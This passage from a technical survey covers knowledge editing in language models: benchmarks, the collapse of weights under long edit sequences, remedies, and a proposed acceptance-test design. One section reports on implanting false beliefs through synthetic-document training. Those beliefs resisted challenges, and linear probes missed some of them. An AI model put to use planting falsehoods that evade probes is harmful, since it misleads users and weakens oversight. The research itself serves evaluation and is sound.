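Several benchmarks lengthen the edit instead of the answer. *AKEW* (2024) supplies each update as a single statement, as a passage such as a biography, and as statements extracted automatically from the passage. UnKEBench, introduced in *Everything is Editable* (2024), contains 1,000 false texts. Each text comes with a question whose answer is the whole text, a rewording of that question, and several questions about single facts in the text. *AnyEdit* (2025) adds a set of long answers from several fields.

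A model can pass UnKEBench's main question by reciting the text it was edited with, which is template overfitting on a larger scale. The smaller questions are a better test because the model must use one fact on its own.

Long answers are also hard to score. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* tests edits on 975 texts from AKEW and scores the answers with ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning. In one text, the musician Maurice Le Boucher has over 20 years of experience on the organ. An answer that changed only "20" to "30" would get this fact wrong but would probably still score well on both measures.

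### Conversations and tasks

LEME generates its two articles separately, and the long-text benchmarks use separate questions. Their results therefore don't show whether an edit holds through a long conversation, a long document or an AI agent's work, which may take dozens of steps.

The more often a model mentions an edited fact, the more chances it has to get it wrong. If each mention had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 mentions in a conversation would be right only 36% of the time. In practice the mentions are not independent, because the model's earlier answers stay in its context and it can copy whichever version of the fact, new or old, it has already given.

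The user's messages are a further risk, since Park and colleagues found that hints at the old answer did more harm in them than in continuous text. An agent also reads files and web pages, and some of these will still contain the old fact. An evaluator testing an edit in this setting would have to score every mention of the fact, because scoring only the final answer would miss an early error that the model later corrected.

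### A thousand edits in a row

People who maintain a model would correct errors as they find them, so Yang and colleagues repeated their question-answering test after 1,000 successive edits, each changing one fact. They used QAEdit questions that all three unedited models had answered wrongly. The table compares the results for Llama-3-8b with the earlier ones for single edits. All figures are percentages under the strict scoring, in which the model writes its own answer and stops by itself.

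| Method | Success, single edit | Success, 1,000 edits | Locality, single edit | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 56.0 | 22.9 | 61.0 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 69.1 | 0.1 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 64.9 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 12.1 | 7.2 | 88.1 | 10.4 |

Across the three models, FT-M averaged 40.5%. The paper reports an average of 9.3% for the other methods, but that figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the results in the paper's table average about 2.8%. FT-M's lead also matters little on Llama-3-8b, where it ruined nearly all the answers to unrelated questions.

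ROME and MEMIT broke the whole model, which lost both the new facts and the old ones. GRACE left unrelated answers intact, but its edits failed under strict scoring even when only one was made.

Batching the edits did not solve the problem. MEMIT did best writing all 1,000 facts at once, and FT-M did best writing them one at a time, but neither reached 30%. In a smaller run, MEMIT wrote 100 facts in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well until later batches disrupted it, and the later batches were less effective from the start.

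### Why the model collapses

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace the collapse of locate-then-edit methods to the size of the edited matrix. Take ROME's update with *C* as the identity matrix. Edit number *n* has the key *kₙ*, replaces the old value *uₙ* = *Wₙ₋₁kₙ* with a new value *vₙ*, and adds the matrix (*vₙ* − *uₙ*)*kₙ*ᵀ/‖*kₙ*‖². If ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the matrix's squared entries, expanding the square gives

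$$\|W_n\|^2=\|W_{n-1}\|^2+\frac{\|v_n-u_n\|^2+2\,u_n^{\top}(v_n-u_n)}{\|k_n\|^2}=\|W_{n-1}\|^2+\frac{\|v_n\|^2-\|u_n\|^2}{\|k_n\|^2}$$

The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is a longer vector than the old one, which is usually the case. Liu and colleagues also found that the method computes longer new values when the matrix is larger. Each edit makes the next one larger, so the matrix grows roughly exponentially. To counter this, they rescale every new value to a fixed length, which they estimate from trial edits on the original model.

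*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* analyzes the damage using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent components of different strengths. Keeping only the strongest components, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of Llama-3's performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These components were also the most sensitive to disturbance, and MEMIT's edits gradually rotated them. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits in rounds of 100, performance was stable for about ten rounds and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. When the researchers removed the parts of each update that affected the strongest components, MEMIT still had 83.5% efficacy after 10,000 zsRE edits.

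### Twenty thousand edits

Liu and colleagues then edited nearly all of CounterFact (20,877 facts) and a zsRE set of 19,086 facts into Llama-3-8B, one at a time. The table's figures are percentages, and its last row combines AlphaEdit with their rescaling.

| Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase | CounterFact neighbourhood | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
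| No edit | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 | 36.1 | 35.1 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 22.3 | 20.3 |
| UltraEdit | 60.1 | 52.9 | 43.9 | 77.6 | 75.2 |
| RLEdit | 65.4 | 49.2 | 47.9 | 81.6 | 78.8 |
| AlphaEdit, rescaled | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

MEMIT appears to succeed half the time on CounterFact even though the model is ruined. Its efficacy and neighbourhood scores add up to exactly 100% before rounding, as they would if the model preferred the same one of the two objects whatever the prompt. On zsRE, which requires the right token to rank first, MEMIT scores 1%.

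Rescaling prevents this collapse. The rescaled model also kept most of its performance on GLUE, whereas scores for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related methods fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits. But the rescaled model's neighbourhood score fell by 29 points, which means many answers about similar subjects had changed.

Rescaling also did not remove template overfitting. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rescaled edits had an efficacy of 90.4% on CounterFact but a paraphrase score of 55.1%. On MQuAKE's multi-step questions, accuracy was steady but low, at 16.7% after 100 edits and 17.5% after 3,000.

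These tests also use the old scoring rules. The unedited model scores 36.1% on zsRE, which suggests that teacher forcing gives it partial credit. Teacher forcing also raised the unedited model's score in Gu and colleagues' experiment. The spectral study also uses CounterFact and zsRE.

After a long sequence of edits, the measured success rate can depend heavily on the scoring. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8b with FT-M, success was 87.9% under the usual scoring and 1.3% under the strict scoring. The rescaled edits may do much better than this, but the 93.2% doesn't show that a user would get the right answer.

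### Half a million real changes

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, used real facts instead of invented ones. They built their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, by comparing successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turning new or changed entries into 506,035 question–answer pairs, grouped into eight periods. Each question also has a plain rewording and a version in the voice of a character, such as a pirate or a noir detective.

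On Llama-2-7b, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 edits. Two simpler approaches did better over the full set. One retrieves the two most similar stored questions and puts them in the prompt with their answers. The other fine-tunes the model with LoRA on each period's facts, optionally merging the new weights with the earlier ones. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3-8b, in percent.

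| Method | Editing question | Rewording | Character's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 |

Retrieval has by far the highest scores, though it roughly doubles the time per answer. Its accuracy is still 25 points lower on the character's version of the question than on the editing question, so unusual wording reduces accuracy even when the weights are unchanged.

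LoRA scored 16 points higher than the unedited model on the editing questions but only 7 points higher on the characters' versions. With merging, the gains were 18 and 16 points, so nearly all of the improvement carried over to the new style. The unedited model's high scores may again include partial credit, since Thede and colleagues built their tests on EasyEdit.

Weight editing has improved since then. Liu and colleagues made 32,541 WikiBigEdit edits to one model and reported 80.5% on the editing questions and 68.7% on the variants. These edits are only about 6% of the benchmark, and the scores again depend on the model's top prediction, but the result shows that long sequences of edits are no longer limited to invented facts.

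### Overfitting or general damage?

After a long sequence of edits, a wrong answer to a reworded question could come from template overfitting or from damage to the whole model. To tell them apart, an evaluator can ask, before and after the sequence, about facts that the model already knew and that no edit touches, using the same question formats as for the edited facts.

| Edited facts, template | Edited facts, new format | Unedited facts, new format | Likely cause |
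|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | As good as before | Template overfitting |
| Low | Low | Much worse than before | General damage |
| Low | Low | As good as before | The edits failed or later edits overwrote them |
| High | Low | Already poor before editing | The format is too hard for the model |

GRACE fits the first pattern. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured an efficacy of 99.1%, a paraphrase score of 10.2% (close to the unedited model's 9.4%) and a neighbourhood score of 88.4%. MEMIT fits the second pattern. For the third pattern, the evaluator can test each edit right after making it and again after the last edit, to distinguish edits that never worked from edits that later ones erased.

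Both problems can also occur together. Let *E* be the success rate on edited facts after the sequence and *U* the rate on unedited facts, with *t* for the template and *f* for the new format. The extra loss on edited facts is

$$\big[E(t)-E(f)\big]-\big[U(t)-U(f)\big]$$

If switching to the new format lowers accuracy from 90% to 50% on edited facts and from 80% to 70% on unedited facts, the edited facts lose an extra 30 points. The other 10 points reflect the model's general difficulty with the format. Comparing *U* before and after the sequence of edits shows how much of that difficulty the editing caused.

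General benchmarks such as GLUE and MMLU can't replace these control questions because they use different formats and can miss damage, as MMLU did in Anand's experiment. The control facts should also resemble the edited ones in subject matter and in how confidently the model answers questions about them, since a model may answer questions about a famous fact correctly in any format.

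## Can editing methods be changed to stop the overfitting?

Changes to editing methods can reduce template overfitting, sometimes by a lot, but none of the remedies below removes it on every test. Some change one step of the edit, such as the search for the new value or the rule for when the edit takes effect. Another uses thousands of documents instead of a single sentence. Another option is to put the fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged.

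### Imitating a model that has read the fact

In ROME and MEMIT, a value vector that produces "Steve Jobs" after any mention of Microsoft can also satisfy the search. Learn the Inference (LTI), a remedy by Zhang and colleagues, narrows the search by requiring the edited model to imitate the unedited one. The unedited model receives "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" followed by the editing prompt, while the edited model receives only the editing prompt.

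Let *p* be the editing prompt, *c* the sentence with the new fact, *xⱼ* the random texts that ROME places before the prompt, and *z* the candidate vector. LTI minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[h_z(p)\,\|\,h(c+p)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[P_z(\cdot\mid p)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid c+p)\big]-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_z(o^{*}\mid x_j+p)$$

The first term compares the two models' internal states at the subject's last token in a later layer, treating them as probability distributions. The second compares their next-token probabilities, and the third is ROME's usual objective. The constants λ, β and α weight the three terms.

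The table gives results for GPT-J on EVOKE, in percent. The rewording column shows how often the new answer was more probable than the old one. The other columns show how often the right answer was more probable than the edit target.

| Method | Rewording | Same subject | Two steps | Edit statement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.5 | 80.4 | 94.2 | 64.8 |
| ROME | 99.3 | 6.8 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
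| ROME with LTI | 96.3 | 28.4 | 69.8 | 49.7 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 17.7 | 50.5 | 39.3 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 91.0 | 29.9 | 61.4 | 48.6 |

LTI doubles ROME's score on two-step questions but lowers its score on rewordings by three points. The gain comes entirely from making the wrong answer, the edit target, less likely. The target's average probability on these questions fell from 41.0% to 11.1%, while the right answer's fell slightly, from 18.0% to 17.2%, so LTI did not make the model better at reaching the right answer. On other questions about the same subject, the target was still more likely than the right answer in about 70% of cases.

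The second term seems to matter most. Without it, ROME with LTI did about as well as plain ROME, whereas removing the first term left part of the improvement. The second term probably helps because the imitated model gives the target a high but not extreme probability, which stops the search from pushing it ever higher. If the unedited model still gives the old answer when the new fact is in its prompt, it is a poor example for LTI to imitate.

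### A lower learning rate

Ye and colleagues got a larger improvement than LTI's by changing two settings. Most locate-then-edit methods search for the value vector with a learning rate of 0.5 and shorten it whenever it grows too long. In Llama-3.1-8B, this produced vectors far outside the model's normal range, even after shortening. With a learning rate of 0.01, the vectors stayed within that range. MEMIT with the new settings scored better than MEMIT with LTI at the old learning rate, both on efficacy and on all four of EVOKE's tests for over-generalisation.

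Ye and colleagues lowered the learning rate and also raised the limit on the number of steps from 25 to 100. MEMIT's optimiser, Adam, moves each coordinate of the vector by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the furthest a coordinate can move falls from about 12.5 to about 1. The remedy therefore probably works by keeping the edit small.

A smaller edit may carry over to fewer rewordings, since a reworded prompt receives only part of the change. Zhang and colleagues found such a trade-off in constrained fine-tuning, where a looser limit on the weights improved the rewording score but made over-generalisation worse. Ye and colleagues' comparison with LTI leaves out rewordings, so it doesn't show whether the smaller edit had this effect. It also covers only one model and doesn't combine LTI with the lower rate.

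Still, two routine settings had more effect on these tests than a carefully designed remedy.

### Varied text before the prompt

CoRE, by Park and colleagues, addresses edits that fail after a distracting sentence. It replaces MEMIT's bland openings with combinations of the subject, the old object and the edit target, and it penalises differences between the model's internal states after different prefixes:

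$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}=\frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\big\|h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\big\|^2$$

Here *hᵢ* is the state after prefix *i* in layer ℓ, *L* is the number of layers included and *D* is the length of the vector.

On Llama-3, CoRE beat MEMIT by 10 points after a hint at the old object and by 9 after a sentence naming it. The new prefixes alone accounted for 7 of the 10 points and 3 of the 9, and the penalty added the rest.

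The training prefixes contain the old object's name but not the related words that CHED uses as hints, so the improvement extends beyond the words used in the edit. However, it is specific to distracting text, and without a prefix CoRE gained less than two points on both CounterFact and zsRE. The penalty could also make the model ignore text that should change its answer, such as "Before the university moved to Scotland", if the model's state is the same after every prefix. CHED doesn't test for this side effect.

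### Controlling when the edit applies

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's internal states as it processes a prompt. For each edit, the method runs the model on 512 pairs of sentences that differ in one name, for example "Apple" and "Google" in a sentence about the maker of the Apple A5 chip. From these it computes a direction *r* that represents the change of fact. A classifier then decides whether the prompt calls for the edit. If so, the method changes the state *h* to

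$$h'=h+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(h^{\top}r)\,r$$

If not, *h* stays as it is. The size of the change, α, is learned in training.

For Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact, Zhong and colleagues report a locality score of 100% and a paraphrase score of 82.2%, compared with 52.3% for MEMIT. The next table gives their EVOKE results for the same model. The first two columns show how often the right answer scored higher than the edit target, and the last two show average probabilities on two-step questions. All values are percentages.

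| Method | Same subject | Two steps | Probability of right answer | Probability of old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 21.4 | 75.1 | 42.4 | 24.7 |
| GRACE | 93.0 | 93.3 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| REACT | 98.2 | 92.3 | 30.9 | 5.1 |

GRACE succeeded on only 1% of CounterFact's rewordings, so its high scores in the first two columns show that a method can pass these tests by doing almost nothing. REACT almost eliminates the old answer, but the right answer is no more probable than with GRACE, so REACT, like LTI, suppresses a wrong answer without helping the model produce the right one.

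Zhong and colleagues trained both the classifier and the editor on CounterFact's training records, and EVOKE takes many of its prompts from CounterFact. REACT's lead was much smaller on MQuAKE, which comes from a different source. There, REACT scored 49.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 49.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, while MEND scored 45.4% and 48.4%.

### Training on many documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning changes the data instead of the editing algorithm. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other texts that treat the new fact as true, and the model being edited trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and prompting.

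They used 24 false facts and, in most tests, gave Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. Some were plausible recent events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league. Others were subtle technical errors or plainly absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The three methods used this description differently:

- For document training, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
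- For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence edits.
- For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and they kept the one that worked best.

The first set of tests checked whether the model used the false fact in related tasks. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A judge model assessed whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one. Document training and prompting both did well except on the absurd facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

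The second set of tests challenged the false fact. In one, the model received an instruction to answer from common sense because its training had included something false. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, but models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was absurd. Letting a Qwen3-32B model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference.

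The third set used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classed the new fact as true and the old one as false, after both prompting and document training. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes to pick out the false ones. The probes found most of them, but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before then.

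The result most relevant to template overfitting comes from Slocum and colleagues, who kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions were used to write them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. More variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact but greatly improved performance on related tasks, so a test using only direct questions would have missed the main benefit.

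Some of that benefit may come from documents that spell out a fact's consequences, since the descriptions used to generate them included possible implications. However, the coding tasks did not resemble the training documents.

The comparison also puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because AlphaEdit changes single links between a subject and an object. Splitting a long description produces many edits about the same subject, and Dong and colleagues found that MEMIT fails in that situation. The experiment shows that AlphaEdit performs poorly on complex stories, but not how the methods compare on one simple fact from CounterFact.

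Document training costs more, about $80 per fact for the main set of documents. Smaller sets can work, since models typically began to accept the false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Absurd facts need more varied documents. Acceptance of one such fact fell from 80% to 50% when the same amount of training used only 2,000 different documents.

A model can also over-generalise from its training. One trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might bring it up when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data and starting each document with a fixed tag reduced such mentions, but the model still raised the topic somewhat more often than before training.

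### Putting the fact in the prompt

Putting the new fact in the prompt doesn't rely on a stored subject key, and the model can combine the fact with what it learned in training. This method did better than most weight edits in the comparisons by Cohen, Huang, Thede and their colleagues.

Park and colleagues report the opposite. IKE, an in-context editing method, succeeded in only 0 to 1% of their cases. But unedited Llama-3 passed the same scoring rule 40% of the time when an ordinary sentence before the prompt merely mentioned the target. IKE's low success rate is therefore more likely due to the set-up than to a general weakness of prompting.

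Putting an edit in the prompt can also make a model over-generalise. On EVOKE's questions about other subjects, adding the edit statement to the prompt lowered unedited GPT-J's score by about 20 points, while a ROME edit without the statement lowered it by only 5. A retrieval system therefore has to leave out facts that don't apply to the question.

The system also has to find the edits that apply to a question. To answer "Who founded the company that makes Windows?", it needs the entry about Microsoft, which the question doesn't name. MeLLo, a method that Zhang and colleagues describe, keeps the edits in an external store and prompts the model repeatedly until its answer is consistent with them. This may find the entry, but it takes several calls to the model.

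When challenged, Slocum and colleagues' prompted models abandoned the facts they had been given. This may matter less for real updates, because those facts were false and the opponent in the debate was arguing for the truth.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a model on documents, each with its fact in the system prompt. The model accepted facts from the prompt more firmly than an untrained model did, but in long arguments it held on to them less firmly than models trained on documents in the usual way.

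### When a test becomes a template

A remedy designed for one test need not help on another. LTI improved all four of EVOKE's scores for over-generalisation, but its objective contains only the affirmative prompt. Nothing in it teaches the model what to do after "is not", the simple change that exposed failures in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*

An editing method could easily include negated prompts, for example by training the model not to answer "Glasgow" after "The headquarters of Gazi University is not in". The negation score would probably rise, but it would no longer measure the same thing, because the test prompt would have the same form as a training prompt. Passing it would be like passing the original editing prompt. The model might still answer "Glasgow" to "Which city does not host the headquarters of Gazi University?"

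Ye and colleagues point out that adding such examples turns an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. For example, Zhang and colleagues experimented with adding extra facts about the edited subject, written in the same form as the test prompts. The resulting gain shows that the model learned that form, but it is weak evidence about any other form.

Choosing a method by its test score has a similar but milder effect. Slocum and colleagues developed their document pipeline on Llama 3 70B, which then gave the best results of the models they tried. They could not tell whether that model accepts new facts more easily or they had tuned the method to it.

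## How should an acceptance test for an edit be designed?

An acceptance test is used to decide whether an edited model may go into use. Its designers set the pass rule before they see any results. A benchmark instead ranks editing methods over thousands of facts, and the method that ranks first can still be unfit for a particular product. Published work supports many of the steps below, but there is no published trial of those introduced as proposals, including the pass rule.

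The example throughout is a fictional regional information service that runs a chat assistant on its own copy of a language model. After local elections, the service edits the names of 200 towns' new mayors into the model's weights. In one of these towns, Eastmere, Imre Dobos has replaced Ruth Calder. The editing template is "The mayor of Eastmere is".

### State the use and what should change

The testers first write down who will ask the questions, in what format, and what kind of answer they need. Residents will ask this assistant questions in a chat, sometimes paste in a news article, and sometimes ask it to draft a letter. They won't send it unfinished sentences, so it matters little if the assistant fails to complete one.

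The next step is to list what the edit should and should not change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) lists, for each edit, the facts that should change along with it and the facts that should stay the same. In Eastmere, the answer to "Is Ruth Calder still the mayor?" should change, but the names of the police chief and the 2019 mayor should not. Dates need special care because a real update, unlike most of CounterFact's invented facts, is true only from a certain day.

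Some consequences of an edit follow from general rules. If the mayor always chairs the town council, for example, Dobos now chairs it. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) checks edited models against such rules with generated questions and answers. Other consequences need a decision. When Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law, they had to consider whether a year on Earth would still be the same length. Their detailed background text for each fact helped settle such questions, and a short note can do the same for a real update.

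Writing the list also exposes edit requests that make no sense. One EVOKE record changes the official language of "English plural", a point of grammar, from English to German. The follow-up question asks for the language family of the official language of "English plural countries". The edited model's reply describes German, and Ye and colleagues present it as a success, but the question has no right answer.

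### Write a family of prompts for each departure

A family is a group of prompts that differ from the template in the same way. The proposal is to write one family for each kind of difference that the intended use allows, and at least two families in which the edit target is the wrong answer. The service needs eight families.

| Family | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Template and close rewordings | The mayor of Eastmere is | Imre Dobos |
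| Residents' own words | whos mayor in eastmere now | Imre Dobos |
| Related text first | Last year's news report about Mayor Calder, then "Who is the mayor today?" | Imre Dobos |
| Checking a claim | Is Ruth Calder still the mayor of Eastmere? | No |
| Two steps | Who is the mayor of the town that hosts the Lake Fair? | Imre Dobos |
| Longer task | Write to the mayor of Eastmere and invite them to open our school. | A letter to Dobos throughout |
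| Same town, other facts | Who was the mayor of Eastmere in 2019? | Ruth Calder |
| Other towns | Who is the mayor of Harlow Bridge? | The same name as before |

Half of the claims in the fourth family should be true, so that a model can't pass by always answering "No". A service that expects residents to argue could add a family of challenges like those in *The Anatomy of an Edit*.

The last two families matter because a test without them rewards a method for applying its edits everywhere. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, measured this with an editor that stores facts outside the model. For 1,689 questions from three datasets, Singh tried every action open to the editor: reciting the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved evidence, or ignoring the edit. Ignoring the edit was never the only action that worked, so an editor that never ignored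 an edit scored exactly as well as one that always chose the best action. When Singh removed the relevant edit from the store for about half of the questions, ignoring the remaining edits became the only right action in 52 cases. The finding applies to questions about edited facts, not to CounterFact's separate neighbourhood prompts.

Testers also have to choose which facts to ask about among those the edit should leave unchanged. Other mayors are an obvious choice, but *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that an edit can also disturb seemingly unrelated facts, because the model represents them similarly to the edited fact. It estimates this risk from the cosine similarity between the two facts' representations, which takes only a partial forward pass per fact. Testers could use this estimate to select the most at-risk facts from a large pool, then add others at random.

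An edit can also be tested without new prompts. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the numerical form of an existing prompt and compares the internal states of the edited and unedited models. AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 99.6% on GPT-2 XL, but the two models' states had an average similarity of only 67.7 out of 100. Low similarity is a useful warning, but it can't serve as a pass rule because it doesn't show whether any answer became wrong.

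The questions should be ones that people would ask. Ye and colleagues criticize another dataset for including an unfinished sentence about the occupation of someone who wrote a paper on two species of the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. The service's chat logs would be a better source of questions.

### Keep the test apart from the edit

Test writers who have seen "The mayor of Eastmere is" will tend to write variations on it. The proposal is to give them only the background note and a table listing each town, its old and new mayors, and the date of the change, and to have someone else write the template family. A script can then flag any prompt in the other families that shares a long run of words with a template.

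Published work usually separates training from testing by fact. Singh keeps every subject on one side of the split, so that a trained component can't do well by memorising names. Shi made design choices on 200 development cases and kept them out of the test set. Separating by fact doesn't stop a method from learning a test's format, as a method trained on negated prompts would.

A stricter test would therefore hold back whole families of prompts. The service could show its editing team examples from four of the eight families and keep the other four sealed until the final run. The team would still know the intended use, which it needs to build a suitable edit. If the method did well on new prompts from the known families but poorly on the sealed families, that would suggest it had learned particular formats.

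### Add controls

The unedited model should also answer every prompt, to show which answers were already right and whether the edit made any worse. When Pohl and colleagues scored generated answers on RippleEdits, unedited GPT-J got 54.3%, more than any of the four editing methods (47.5% to 53.7%).

The same control can reveal a broken test. Singh found that one setting in EasyEdit restores the original weights before the editing call finishes, so any answers generated afterwards come from the unedited model. If the edited and unedited models give identical answers throughout, the testers should suspect a fault of this kind.

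For facts that the edit should not change, the unedited model's answers are a better reference than a dataset's answer key, as Liu and colleagues argued in their study of locality scores. For a chat assistant, testers should compare whole answers by meaning, since a change of wording is harmless.

Locality tests should also include only facts that the model answered correctly before the edit. Shi does this, and separates facts with the same relation as the edit from unrelated ones. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B kept 83% of the unrelated facts but only 42% of those with the same relation. A locality test with only unrelated questions would have missed most of that damage.

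Another control gives the unedited model the new fact in its prompt. It shows whether the model can do the task when given the fact, and how well the simplest alternative to editing would perform. In Singh's test of 100 RippleEdits edits on Qwen2.5-7B, putting retrieved facts in the prompt scored 43.8%, compared with 16.8% for AlphaEdit and 14.5% for ROME. An operator with those results would have little reason to edit the weights.

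Finally, the testers ask about facts that the model already knew, in the same formats as the edited ones. Shi applied a version of this control to two-step questions, keeping only those that the unedited model had answered correctly with its original facts. After fine-tuning changed the first fact in each chain, Qwen2.5-7B answered 37% of the questions correctly. The model had done the same kind of reasoning before, so most of the loss must come from the edit. Some of it may come from missing knowledge, because the model didn't know every fact needed for the new second step. To detect general damage, the service can ask about 200 towns whose mayors have not changed, both before and after editing.

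### Generate answers as the product will

Yang and colleagues recommend letting the model write its own answer and stop by itself. *EtCon* (2025) follows them and adds an instruction to reason step by step. An acceptance test should include that instruction only if the product uses it, and should copy the product's chat format, system prompt and length limit.

Some recent work still uses older scoring methods. *KLOD* (2026), for instance, uses teacher forcing. A package's built-in score can be misleading. In Singh's results for WISE on GPT-J, EasyEdit scored 141 of 147 edits as successful, but the model generated the right answer for only 98.

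The test should also run on the same software as the product, with all 200 edits in place. In Singh's own editor, for example, a check meant to block edits that didn't fit the question ran in the scoring code but not in the code that generated answers. Another check compared the best-matching stored edit with the second-best, so it did nothing in tests that stored one edit at a time. With 400 stored edits, it raised locality from 57% to 100%.

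Each answer then gets a label, such as right, old answer, edit target in the wrong place, other error or refusal. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* does part of this by checking every generated text for both the old and the new object. Refusals need a separate label because dropping them can distort a comparison. Slocum and colleagues scored only the answers that remained after refusals were dropped, and on questions about events after the model's training data ended, their unedited model refused about half the time and their fine-tuned model about a fifth. If a resident asks for the mayor's name and gets a refusal, the service should count it as a failure.

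A judge model can assign most of the labels, but its mistakes limit what the test can certify. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured rate is

$$q=a\,p+b\,(1-p)$$

With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05, a perfect model would score 95%, and a model that is right 97% of the time would score 92.3%. The better of Pohl and colleagues' two judges agreed with people in 90 to 96% of cases, so it could not reliably certify a 95% success rate by itself. Solving the equation for *p* corrects the score on average if *a* and *b* are known. More directly, people could recheck every rejected answer in families close to the minimum, along with a random sample of accepted ones. At a measured rate of 92%, they would have only 80 rejections to recheck per 1,000 answers.

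Ye and colleagues ran their judge at temperature 0, which makes its scores nearly repeatable, and told it to give the lower score when in doubt. They compared it with human raters on 100 two-step answers, but a judge that scores those accurately may still score a long letter wrongly, so each family needs its own check. Pohl and colleagues chose mostly difficult answers for their human ratings. In 150 of the 200 cases, a matching answer appeared only late in at least one method's text. This is a good way to find a judge's weaknesses, but the resulting agreement rate doesn't apply to ordinary answers without reweighting.

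Gu and colleagues warn that judge models are highly sensitive to the wording of their instructions, so the testers should settle that wording before the final run. They should also hide which model produced each answer from both the judge and the human raters.

### Set the pass rule

Under the proposed rule, the edited model passes only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is at or above the minimum for every family. Each minimum depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The service chooses 90% for all eight families.

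The test does not average across families, because an average can hide one that fails. In Singh's RippleEdits results, Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.2% overall before editing and 14.5% after ROME edits. Its accuracy on the edits' consequences rose from 4.3% to 16.5%, while its accuracy on facts that should stay the same fell from 37.2% to 10.7%.

The test counts every edit, including those that fail on the template. Cohen and colleagues left such edits out of RippleEdits, which makes sense in a study of how successful edits spread, but a resident will ask about the failed ones too. A family also fails if it misses its minimum for reasons unrelated to the edit, because the resident gets a wrong answer either way. The controls are there to find the cause.

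Requiring every family to pass keeps the risk of a wrong acceptance low. If the true success rate in any family is below the minimum, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing that family, and therefore of passing the whole test. The risk of rejecting a good model grows with the number of families, but a larger sample reduces it.

### How many edits and prompts are enough?

Suppose the minimum is 95% and no answer is wrong. A model with a true success rate of exactly 95% gets *n* independent answers right in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% once

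$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

If a model completes 59 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 95%. No smaller test gives this assurance, but this one rejects many good models. A model that is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing (0.99⁵⁹). A larger test can allow a few failures and give the same assurance.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 99% model passes |
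|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

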